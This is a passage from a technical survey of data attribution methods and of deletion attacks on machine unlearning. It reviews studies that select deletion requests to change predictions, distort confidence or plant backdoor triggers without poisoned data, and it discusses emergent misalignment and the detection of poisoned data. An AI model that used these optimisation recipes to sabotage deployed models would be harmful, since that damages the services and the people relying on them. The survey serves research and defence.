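| A, B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A, E | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2 | 3 |
| B, D | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 |
| C, E | −0.1 | −0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| D, F | −0.4 | −0.2 | 5 | 5 |

The ranks differ by one in two rows, so the squared differences add up to 2. With $m = 5$ subsets, the rank correlation is

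$$1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{12}{120} = 0.9$$

Most of the actual changes are much smaller than predicted, but LDS doesn't measure this gap because it compares only ranks. LDS also depends on how much data the researcher removes. The LoRIF tests removed random halves of the data, so their scores of 0.2 to 0.4 aren't comparable with scores from studies that remove 1 per cent.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the effects of removals add up, the correlation over random subsets (the LDS) equals the correlation between the estimated and true effects of single examples. The LDS can therefore be used to estimate roughly how much the scores help an attacker. If estimated and true effects are normally distributed with correlation $r$, deleting the examples with the highest estimates produces, on average, $r$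 times the largest change possible with that number of deletions. With $r = 0.25$, an attacker would get a quarter of that change. Random deletions would achieve almost nothing on average, so even weak scores are useful.

Real data often violate both assumptions, because a few examples can dominate and similar examples can mask one another. Removing random subsets barely tests for these effects. A random 1 per cent of 50,000 images includes any of the top ten in only about one draw in ten, and two or more of them in fewer than one in 200.

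### Differentiating through the whole training run

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid this assumption by calculating the metagradient, the derivative of the final model's output taken back through every step of training. The recurrence for $r_t$ given earlier runs forwards and follows one training example. Run backwards, the same calculation scores every training example for one target in a single pass. For plain gradient descent, with the losses in each batch summed, it is

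$$\Delta_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\Delta_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j} = -\sum_{t\,:\,j \in B_t} \eta_t\,\Delta_{t+1}^\top \nabla \ell_j(\theta_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, and $\Delta_t$ measures how the final output responds to a small change in the parameters at that step. The pass starts with the gradient of the output at the final parameters. Removing example $j$ lowers its weight $w_j$ by one, so the predicted effect of removal is $-\partial f/\partial w_j$.

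A model with one parameter shows why this can matter. Suppose $\theta$ starts at 0 and two training examples have the losses $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$. With a learning rate of 0.25, two training steps take $\theta$ to 1 and then to 1.5. Without the first example, they take it to 0.75 and then to 1.3125, so removing that example lowers the result by 0.1875. The metagradient predicts a fall of 0.125. The influence function, calculated at 1.5, predicts a rise of $(1.5-1)/2 = 0.25$. Its sign would be right for a fully trained model, which would end at 2 with both examples and at 3 without the first. The sign is wrong here because both examples increase $\theta$ early in training, so removing one makes $\theta$ increase more slowly.

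The derivative is useful only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the examples' weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that treating the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point was often sufficient. The scores then leave out the data's effect during those first steps.

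They also fix the random seed and the data order, so two training runs differ only in the removed data.

Under these conditions, MAGIC predicted the effect of random removals almost perfectly. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1 per cent subsets of CIFAR-10 and retrained a ResNet-9, a small image network, the LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the LDS was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by at least a factor of ten. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older methods, because they are designed to predict the average over many training runs rather than the result of one fixed run.

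Accuracy falls as more data is removed, because the linear estimate has to cover a larger change. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the LDS for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 was 0.91 when they removed 1 per cent of the data and 0.78 when they removed 5 per cent. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, it was above 0.99 at both removal levels.

For a single target, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once, or about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as training, although that time hardly grows with the number of targets. MAGIC, the most accurate method, is therefore also the fastest for changing one prediction. But an attacker using it would need the full training set and the exact training procedure, and the service would have to retrain with the same seed and data order. If the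 service draws a new seed, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the scores from several runs, which would predict the average result but multiply the computation.

### Many targets at once

Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can score any weighted sum of targets, so an attacker who wants to raise the total loss on a group of similar inputs needs only one pass, however large the group. Separate scores for each input normally require one pass per input.

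Chen and colleagues reduce this computation by running fewer passes, each on a different mixture of targets, and estimating the separate scores from the results. Their method, SPELL, chooses mixtures so that targets with large scores don't dominate the others. The table gives its LDS for 500 targets after removing 1 per cent of the data.

| Backward passes | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Language model, children's stories |
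|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using a fifth of the passes gives about half of the full accuracy. This reduces compute by less than a factor of five, because each backward pass in the sketch also needs an extra forward pass to calculate the backward pass's contribution to each target's scores.

A companion method, MAGE, is instead designed to reproduce the whole table of scores as closely as possible. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its relative error was 0.16, far below SPELL's 0.78, but its LDS was 0.34. A few targets with very large scores dominate the total error, so a method can have a low total error and still be inaccurate for most targets.

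### Sources of error along the way

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied what causes errors in methods that follow the training run. They left one example out of one training step, repeated the rest of the run and compared the actual change in loss with the method's estimate. This is a narrower test than deleting the example entirely, which would remove it from every pass through the data.

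Influence scores can be wrong partly because their formulas don't match the training procedure. Most assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which scales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. Removing an example changes those averages and therefore the size of later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that accounts for this. The table shows rank correlations with the actual effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried for each model.

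| Model and data | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
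| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula was better in every case, but the learning rate often mattered more than the choice of formula. The method uses a linear approximation at each training step, which adds a small error. Larger steps make larger errors, which build up over the rest of the run, so estimates are worst for examples seen early. In a test on MNIST, the linear approximation caused most of the error that remained after Deng and colleagues corrected for the optimizer. Rounding and other hardware effects were small.

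MAGIC avoids the mismatch by differentiating the actual optimizer, but it still relies on a straight-line estimate. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the likely error for each example without retraining. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the measured parameter errors, so they can flag scores that are probably unreliable.

### When the run is long

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on language models trained from scratch, which takes much longer than training a ResNet-9 or fine-tuning. The models learned arithmetic from a mixture of web text and synthetic problems, and each score applied to a block of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). In a model with 86 million parameters, the running metagradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at each step of the backward pass. Even at 0.4 per cent, growth over 30,518 steps multiplies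 the metagradient by about $10^{53}$, and the standard 32-bit format can't store numbers above about $10^{38}$. As a result, 44.7 per cent of the scores weren't finite numbers.

Lee and colleagues then capped the metagradient during the backward pass. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 with one seed and 0.22 with another. Each figure came from 12 retrained models, and neither was distinguishable from chance.

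Short stretches of training were much more predictable. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 152 million parameters for 100 more steps from each of four stages of learning, and scored only the blocks used in those steps. They repeated the 100 steps 48 times per stage, leaving out a different 1 per cent of the blocks each time. The median LDS was 0.86 at the stage where the model first solved some test problems and 0.99 at the other three. Simple gradient similarity at the starting checkpoint reached only 0.21 and 0.13 at the two stages where they tried it.

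The accuracy quickly disappeared as the stretches of training got longer. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. The number of steps may not be the only cause, because the longer stretches also involved more data or more passes over the same data. A service that uses customer data only in a brief fine-tuning stage would be a more predictable target than one that uses it throughout training.

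Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rank correlations were at most 0.09. The top 5 per cent of blocks in one run overlapped with the top 5 per cent in another about as much as expected by chance. An attacker who scored blocks in their own copy of this training run would therefore learn almost nothing about which blocks mattered most in the service's run.

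Groups of similar data were more consistent. The synthetic problems came in four families: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and code. In every run, worked examples and isolated facts were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Lee and colleagues then removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks at a time and trained on the rest for eight passes, with three seeds per family.

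| Removed blocks | Average problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 143.7 |
| Random blocks | 148 |

The result for worked examples partly reflects formatting, because only that family used the same layout as the test problems. But it suggests that a group that owns a whole category of data, like the romance novelists Cianfarani and Cohen imagine, could have a predictable effect without ranking individual examples. Each family made up an eighth of the data in this experiment, far more than a typical attacker could delete.

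### How many images support one prediction?

The best-known removal test in deep networks, by Ilyas and colleagues, predates all of these methods. To estimate the effect of each training image directly, they trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and many more on subsets of other sizes. For each target image, they recorded the margin, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the margin from the list of training images in each subset, with a penalty that pushed the weights of unimportant images to zero. On new random subsets, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margin.

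These weights also identified images whose removal changed the prediction. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or 0.4 per cent of the training set, made the network misclassify the test image. Researchers call the smallest set with this effect the test image's data support. Any set that works gives an upper limit on the size of the data support. When Ilyas and colleagues gave chosen images wrong labels instead of removing them, 35 were enough to cause a misclassification.

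Yang and colleagues had to remove 1 to 4 per cent of the training set on average to change a logistic regression's prediction, but the tasks differ too much to conclude that deep networks are easier to change. The CIFAR-10 result does show that poor influence estimates don't make a deep network's predictions safe, because the sets whose removal would change those predictions exist whether or not a method that uses little compute can find them.

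Datamodels suit an attack on a service that retrains from scratch, because they predict the average over many training runs rather than the result of one seed. They also take a lot of computation. The 300,000 networks trained on random halves of the data took 17 seconds each on one graphics processor, which adds up to about 59 days, or about a week on a machine with eight. The same networks can be reused for every target. An attacker would still need the whole training set and would have to control up to 200 particular images in it.

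### Tracing a wrong prediction to poisoned data

A defender may also want to delete top-ranked examples, to undo an attack on the training data. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) started from one test image that a network misclassified because someone had poisoned part of the training set. They tried to find the poisoned images, remove them and correct the prediction by retraining.

Ordinary influence scores often failed to identify poisoned training images. Δ-Influence instead calculates how each training image's score changes when the test image is randomly relabeled and slightly altered, such as by blurring or rotation. Relabeling and altering the test image breaks the link between the poisoned images and the wrong prediction, so the poisoned images' scores tend to fall each time. Scores of clean images show no consistent pattern. The method flags an image if its score falls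 sharply under nearly all of the alterations.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images. The numbers of flagged images are calculated from the reported detection rates and precision.

| Type of poison | EK-FAC: poisons found | EK-FAC: images flagged | Δ-Influence: poisons found | Δ-Influence: images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern across the image, wrong label | 100% | about 17,000 | 100% | about 3,800 |
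| Small patch, wrong label | 67% | about 12,000 | 99% | about 2,800 |
| Faint alterations, correct label | 17% | about 11,000 | 19% | about 2,900 |

Li and colleagues counted a repair as successful if fewer than 5 per cent of the affected test images still received the poisoner's label after retraining. Across CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, Δ-Influence succeeded in all six cases and EK-FAC in three. But even Δ-Influence flagged thousands of clean images. A defender can tolerate these errors if the network's overall accuracy holds up, but they would use up an attacker's small deletion budget.

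Δ-Influence found only 97 of the 500 poisons of the third type, Witches' Brew, yet retraining without the flagged images eliminated the attack. Removing only the other 403 poisons left it fully effective. Li and colleagues conclude that a few of the poisons cause nearly all of the attack's effect. The two removals aren't fully comparable, because the flagged set also included about 2,800 clean images, some of which may have contributed to the wrong prediction. Poisons are also an easier test for influence scores than ordinary data, because they are designed to influence particular predictions.

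### Removing influential sentences

Two studies from 2026 removed top-ranked text from language models' training data. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn a grammar rule from sentences that don't contain it. They trained five models with about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 15 grammatical phenomena. The tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

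For each phenomenon, Dai and colleagues used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences, then removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that did not contain the phenomenon itself (about 2.5 per cent of the data). They retrained and compared the result with that of removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the top-ranked sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra fall ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

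The effects were also specific. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on any other by 0.3. Dai and colleagues measured these drops on sentence pairs they hadn't used for the ranking. Removing sentences chosen because they shared words with the test pairs did less damage than removing those chosen by influence. However, each retrained model kept the original model's starting parameters and data order, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rankings would work on a run with a new seed.

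Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did vary the seed when they studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful data starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and it then gave harmful answers to about 45 per cent of test questions. They then removed a fifth of the examples, using different methods to choose them, and retrained the model with 12 combinations of starting parameters and data order.

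| Removed fifth of the training data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Highest influence scores | about 40% |
| Lowest influence scores | almost 55% |

Every example was bad advice, but removing the least influential ones made the model noticeably worse. A ranking meant for repairing a model can therefore also be used to find deletions that would harm it. The effects were small given that 1,180 examples, a fifth of the data, were removed, probably because the data were so repetitive. Training on a random 5 per cent of the examples produced slightly more harmful answers than training on all of them, so the four-fifths left after the removal could still teach the behaviour. A single prediction near the decision boundary may depend on far fewer examples.

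Simple gradient similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC here. Its scores were also stable across seeds, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, unlike the scores in Lee and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that gradient similarity at the end of training mostly reflects an example's content, while a metagradient also depends on chance details of one run, such as when the example appeared. Stable scores can still be inaccurate for single examples, but retraining with new seeds showed that these scores were informative for large groups. Scores from other models were less useful. They sometimes correlated negatively with OLMo's scores for career advice, and removing data based on them usually had a smaller effect.

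### What do high-scoring examples contain?

Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For cases that only the first model got right, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences came from the removed group. For sentences such as "There are few cars", the best method reached 86 per cent. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", it reached 30 per cent, although a simple word search found relevant sentences every time. For facts, the best results were 35 per cent on one corpus and 26 per cent on another.

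For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris but not France, and only 19 per cent mentioned both. Of the top ten sentences, 22 per cent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives very short texts too much weight. An attacker relying on such scores might waste deletions on these fragments.

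But a high score can be correct even when the sentence lacks the expected content. Dai and colleagues removed only sentences without the grammatical phenomenon, and this still lowered accuracy. A service that screened deletion requests by topic could therefore miss influential ones. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence scores could help people make "strategically harmful removal requests".

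Their filtered models also show how hard it can be to remove a fact, even with complete access to the data. For each fact the model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities, and many that mentioned only one. On the first corpus, the original model got about 113 of the 601 facts supported by the text right. The filtered model got 52 of these wrong but got some right that the original had missed, so accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points. Some of the gains came from removing competing answers. For example, with fewer mentions of Warsaw in the training data, a model could become more likely to name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

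## What can an attacker achieve by deleting a few genuine examples?

Sindlinger and colleagues found it hard to remove a fact from a language model, but most published deletion attacks have the easier goal of changing the predictions for a few chosen inputs, usually on a model that the service updates rather than retrains. In simulations, these attacks succeed far more often than random deletions. However, they typically delete hundreds or thousands of examples, and few of the tests involved retraining the model.

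### From a yes-or-no choice to a sliding weight

Zhao and colleagues give each training example $p$ within the attacker's reach an indicator $\omega_p$, which is 1 if the attacker requests its deletion and 0 if not. Gradient methods can't search over yes-or-no choices, so the researchers let $\omega_p$ take any value between 0 and 1 and pass it through a steep S-shaped curve. If the service uses the second-order update of Warnecke and colleagues, the parameters after unlearning are

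$$\theta_u = \theta^* + H^{-1}\sum_p s(\omega_p)\,\nabla \ell_p(\theta^*), \qquad s(\omega) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\varphi(2\omega-1)}}$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the trained parameters and $\varphi$ sets the steepness of the curve. With $\varphi = 10$, an example with weight 0.4 counts as 12 per cent deleted, and one with weight 0.6 as 88 per cent deleted. The attacker adjusts the weights to lower the attack loss $L_{adv}$, measured after the update, and finally requests the deletion of every example whose weight is at least 0.5.

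The derivative of the attack loss shows how this relates to ranking by influence:

$$\frac{\partial L_{adv}}{\partial \omega_p} = s'(\omega_p)\;\nabla L_{adv}(\theta_u)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_p(\theta^*)$$

Apart from the factor $s'$, this is the influence score of example $p$ on the attack loss, with the loss gradient taken at the updated parameters. If all the weights start equal, the first step therefore ranks the examples by influence. Later steps recalculate the ranking as $\theta_u$ changes.

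The recalculation matters because the loss that Zhao and colleagues chose depends on which rival label currently scores highest. The loss is that label's score minus the score of the label the attacker wants, or zero once the wanted label leads. Suppose a target input scores 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, and the attacker wants C. At first, only deletions that lower A relative to C reduce the loss. Once A drops below 4, B becomes the main rival, and deletions that lower only A no longer help. A single ranking made at the start would not reflect this change.

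The method still ignores leverage because it keeps the Hessian of the full training set. This causes no error if the service applies the same update. In that case, an attacker who knows the parameters can calculate the result of a deletion before requesting it.

The formula itself does not limit the number of deletions. *Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses similar relaxed weights but requires them to add up to a fixed number, which sets the size of the forget set. It looks for the forget sets whose influence is hardest to remove, in order to test unlearning methods rather than to harm predictions.

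### Chosen deletions against random ones

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and on Diabetes, a set of 70,692 health survey responses with 21 features each. The attacker wanted the model to give each target input a particular wrong label. As a baseline, they deleted random training examples. The table gives attack success rates over ten trials with different random seeds.

| Unlearning method | Diabetes: random | Diabetes: chosen | CIFAR-10: random | CIFAR-10: chosen |
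|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order update | 4% | 100% | 8% | 80% |
| Second-order update | 6% | 100% | 10% | 82% |
| Unrolling SGD | 4% | 100% | 6% | 78% |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 8% | 98% | 4% | 74% |
| SISA | 47% | 74% | 13% | 67% |

The first four methods adjust the existing parameters. For example, Unrolling SGD computes the deleted examples' gradients at the initial weights and adds them to the final weights. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the updates the service recorded for batches containing the deleted examples. SISA is the only method in the table that retrains anything, and chosen deletions had their smallest advantage against it.

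On Diabetes, random deletions under SISA produced the wanted label in 47 per cent of attempts, compared with 74 per cent for chosen deletions. If the error ranges in the table are standard errors, as in the paper's figures, this gap is just under two standard errors, which is weak evidence that the choice of examples mattered. The gap on CIFAR-10 is much clearer. For both datasets, retraining the shards without deleting anything would have been a useful control, because it would show how often a target's label changes by chance.

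These results show that chosen deletions work better than random ones. The main text doesn't give the deletion budget or the number of targets, so it's unclear how few deletions an attack needs.

### Harm from the data or from the update?

After deletion, a model can get worse because it lost useful data or because the unlearning method damaged it. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) gives a way to tell these causes apart by deleting 25 genuine images and comparing a retrained model with two approximate updates. One update uses influence functions. The other, Fisher unlearning, mainly adds noise to the parameters, scaled by how sensitive the predictions are to each one. The table gives accuracy on all test images.

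| Deleted images | Before deletion | Retrained | Influence update | Fisher update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 sevens from MNIST | 99.0% | 98.9% | 90.2% | 84.4% |
| 25 MNIST images with the worst raw scores | 99.0% | 98.7% | 11.7% | 78.2% |
| 25 deer from CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 91.0% | 80.3% | 66.8% |

Retraining without the 25 images hardly changed overall accuracy in any of the three cases, so nearly all of the damage came from the updates. In the worst case, the influence update left a digit classifier about as accurate as guessing. The deleted images were about 0.06 per cent of the MNIST images used for training.

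The size of that collapse partly reflects how the researchers implemented the update. Their printed formula has the opposite sign from the removal formula derived earlier, and it combines an averaged Hessian with a sum of gradients, which makes the step too large by a factor of the number of examples. Results also depended heavily on the settings, with accuracy ranging from 16 to 88 per cent when they used the influence update to delete a random 5 per cent of CIFAR-10.

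Broken updates can't fully explain Zhao and colleagues' result, because random deletions with the same updates rarely produced the label the attacker wanted. But random deletion is a weak control. A training example that the model fits badly has a large gradient, so deleting it makes the update larger. The attack can exploit this even if retraining without that example would change little. The direct test would be to retrain from scratch without the chosen forget sets.

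Some of Zhao and colleagues' attacks affected many inputs besides their targets. After a successful attack on one test input, the researchers checked whether the same deletions also changed the labels of the inputs most similar to it, as measured in the network's last internal layer. With groups of 50 similar inputs, the attack succeeded on the whole group in Diabetes and on 85 per cent of it in CIFAR-10. This would suit an attacker who wants to harm a whole class of people. However, the attack also often succeeded on random groups of the same size, though less often than on similar inputs, which suggests that the deletions disturbed the model broadly. A service that checked the model's accuracy after each update might notice this.

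Deleting examples at random, without ranking them by influence, can also do harm. Zhao and colleagues randomly removed records of white defendants, the smaller of the two groups in their test, from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The gap in how the model treated the two groups widened as they removed more of these records, up to half. In *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2024), randomly removing 2 to 10 per cent of the training images weakened classifiers trained to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs.

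### Larger budgets and repetitive data

In an experiment where all the deletions came from a single class, Zhao and colleagues deleted 1 to 5 per cent of the training images in CIFAR-10 and 5 to 25 per cent of the training data in Diabetes. The success rate rose with the share deleted, and chosen deletions did better than random ones from the same class. Small random deletions had very little effect.

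The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, so these percentages mean that the attack deleted between 500 and 2,500. Each class has only 5,000 training images, so at the upper end the attacker removes half of that class's images. The Diabetes budgets correspond to as many as 3,500 to 17,700 people, depending on how many of the responses the researchers used for training.

Repetition in the data also matters. Zhao and colleagues divided each class into clusters of similar examples and built two training sets, one with 10 per cent of each cluster and one with 50 per cent. They then deleted between two and ten examples per cluster. The attack succeeded more often on the smaller, less repetitive set, as leverage would suggest, because each example supplies more of the curvature in its direction when there are fewer similar ones. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition,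 because the same number of deletions removes five times as large a share of the smaller set.

### Choosing deletions with a surrogate

An attacker who can't inspect the model can use a surrogate model to choose which examples to delete. Zhao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three image networks, counting any wrong label as a success. Deletions chosen with ResNet-18 worked in 86 per cent of attempts against VGG-16 and 75 per cent against MobileNetV2. The lowest success rate was 68 per cent, for deletions chosen with VGG-16 and used against MobileNetV2. When the surrogate had the same architecture as the real model, the attack always succeeded.

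The attack also worked when the attacker assumed the wrong unlearning method. On the Diabetes dataset, success rates for attacks aiming at a specific wrong label ranged from 88 to 100 per cent across first-order updates, second-order updates and unrolling SGD.

These rates are compatible with the experiments of Lee and colleagues, in which scores from one training run gave almost no information about another. The three methods in Zhao and colleagues' test compute an update from the deleted examples' gradients without retraining, so a deletion that moves the parameters in a harmful direction under one method will tend to do so under the others. The transfer tests lack a random baseline.

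### Changing confidence instead of the label

Changing a model's confidence can do harm even if the predicted label stays the same. For example, a bank that sets interest rates by predicted risk would charge an approved applicant more if the model became less confident that she would repay. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relaxed keep-or-delete weights to make a model overconfident or underconfident about chosen inputs without changing their predicted labels.

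Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. With a ResNet-18 and first-order unlearning, the attack raised this error on CIFAR-10 from 0.10 to 0.34, while random deletions left it at 0.10. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.20 to 0.43, and random deletions again had almost no effect. Averaging several networks reduced the damage but didn't prevent it, and neither did rescaling the confidence scores afterwards.

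Qian and colleagues chose deletion candidates from the training examples nearest to each target. They don't say how many they deleted, so the result can't be compared with others by budget. They also report that deletions chosen for the first-order update raised calibration error under SISA, where the service retrains the affected shards. This is better evidence than a result for a single update formula, but it again needs a comparison with retraining when nothing has been deleted.

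### Reasoning models and influence without curvature

Optimising the weights through an unlearning update takes too much compute for a model with billions of parameters. Qian and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the attack loss changes in a straight line, so the attacker only needs an update that points in the right direction. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, simplify it further for reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. They choose the weights that maximise

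$$\sum_i \omega_i\;\nabla J(\theta^*)^\top \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*)$$

where $J$ is a measure of how well the model's answers match what the attacker wants. Each training example contributes a separate term, the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of the attacker's objective. For a fixed budget of $k$ deletions, the best choice is therefore just the $k$ examples with the highest scores.

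This score is gradient similarity, which is the influence score without its curvature term. It suits a single small step of gradient ascent, but over many steps the gradients change and the ranking can become inaccurate.

Dropping the requirement about direction can also increase side effects. Suppose the attacker's objective has gradient (1, 0), and two training examples have gradients (3, 3) and (1, 0). Their inner products with the objective are 3 and 1, so the first example ranks higher. Deleting it advances the attack three times as far as deleting the second, but also moves the model just as far in an unrelated direction, which may visibly damage other answers. A score based on direction alone would rank the second example higher.

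Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two reasoning models, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. They picked 20 target sentences that each model had classified correctly, then unlearned 1 to 5 per cent of the training data by gradient ascent. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's final answer was wrong and a separate language model judged the written reasoning consistent with that answer.

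Chosen deletions succeeded more often than random deletions of the same size at every budget, and larger budgets worked better. The paper shows these success rates only as curves. It gives a figure for just one comparison, a success rate three times the random baseline at a 5 per cent budget. That figure is for requests with text added to the examples, which were consistently more effective than genuine ones. With 20 targets, one extra success changes the rate by five percentage points, so small differences between the curves mean little.

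A test on ordinary language models gives a clearer figure for genuine data. The attacker aimed to ruin the model's responses to chosen prompts, and the service used RMU, an unlearning method that works on a model's internal representations. For Mistral-7B, the overlap between its answers and the reference answers fell by nearly 100 per cent after deletions the attacker chose and by about 38 per cent after random ones. The drop after random deletions shows that RMU was already unreliable without an attack.

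None of these models was retrained without the deleted data. The surrogate test in the same paper is even less like a genuine deletion request, because the researchers used a surrogate to choose tweets and then applied the unlearning update for those tweets to a film-review model that had never been trained on them. A service that checked its records would reject such requests. The reported transfer scores of 0.85 and 0.94 are relative to the highest success rate in the comparison, so they don't mean that 85 or 94 per cent of attempts succeeded.

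### A trigger without poisoned data

*Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks with a different goal, which is to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a hidden trigger, such as a faint pattern over an image, and then predicts a label that the attacker chose. Backdoor attacks usually put altered examples in the training data, but in one variant of this attack every training example is genuine, and the attacker chooses the trigger and the forget set together.

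The search lowers the loss on clean images, the loss on images with the trigger, and the number of deletions together. Because it penalises deletions, their number does not have to be fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues gave the attacker between 10 and 50 per cent of the training data, spread evenly over the classes. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 and the first-order update. Before any deletion, the network's accuracy was 91.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 62.4 per cent on a 100-class version of TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs.

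| Dataset and attacker's share | Share of training set deleted | Trigger success: chosen / random | Accuracy on clean images: chosen / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 2.1% | 72.3% / 1.8% | 87.1% / 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 30% | 3.5% | 84.8% / 2.0% | 83.5% / 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 4.1% | 92.3% / 1.7% | 78.9% / 85.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 10% | 2.8% | 54.5% / 0.3% | 60.4% / 61.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 50% | 7.7% | 79.3% / 0.4% | 52.5% / 59.6% |

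The success rates are more precise than those for reasoning models because they cover a large share of the test images rather than a few targets. But the baseline used a random trigger as well as random deletions, so we can't tell how much the deletions contributed. A carefully designed pattern can mislead an image classifier that nobody has tampered with, so the experiment also needed a control that applied an optimised trigger to the original model.

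More successful attacks also did more visible damage. An attacker with half of the CIFAR-10 data reached a 92 per cent success rate, but accuracy on clean images fell by 12 percentage points, compared with about 6 for random deletions of the same size. A larger unlearning step also raised the trigger's success rate and lowered clean accuracy.

Other people's deletion requests weakened the attack, but it still succeeded about 75 per cent of the time when 60 per cent of the deleted images came from ordinary users. Liu and colleagues also trained surrogates to imitate the real model's outputs, and these were less dependable than the surrogates in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Success rates ranged from 22 to 65 per cent and were lowest when a MobileNetV2 imitated a ResNet-18.

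All of these tests without poisoned data used approximate updates. Liu and colleagues tested SISA only for the variant in which the attacker first plants altered examples, so their results don't show that deleting genuine data alone can create a backdoor in a retrained model.

### How many deletions, and whose data?

Several of these attacks delete a small share of the training set, but that share is still many examples. The table converts the reported shares into counts.

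| Test | Share deleted | Number deleted | Data the attacker could choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1–5% | 500–2,500 | one class |
| Zhao and colleagues, Diabetes | 5–25% | up to 3,500–17,700 | one class |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.1–4.3% | 1,050–2,150 | 5,000–25,000 images |
| Liu and colleagues, TinyImageNet | 2.7–8.0% | about 1,350–4,000 | about 5,000–25,000 images |
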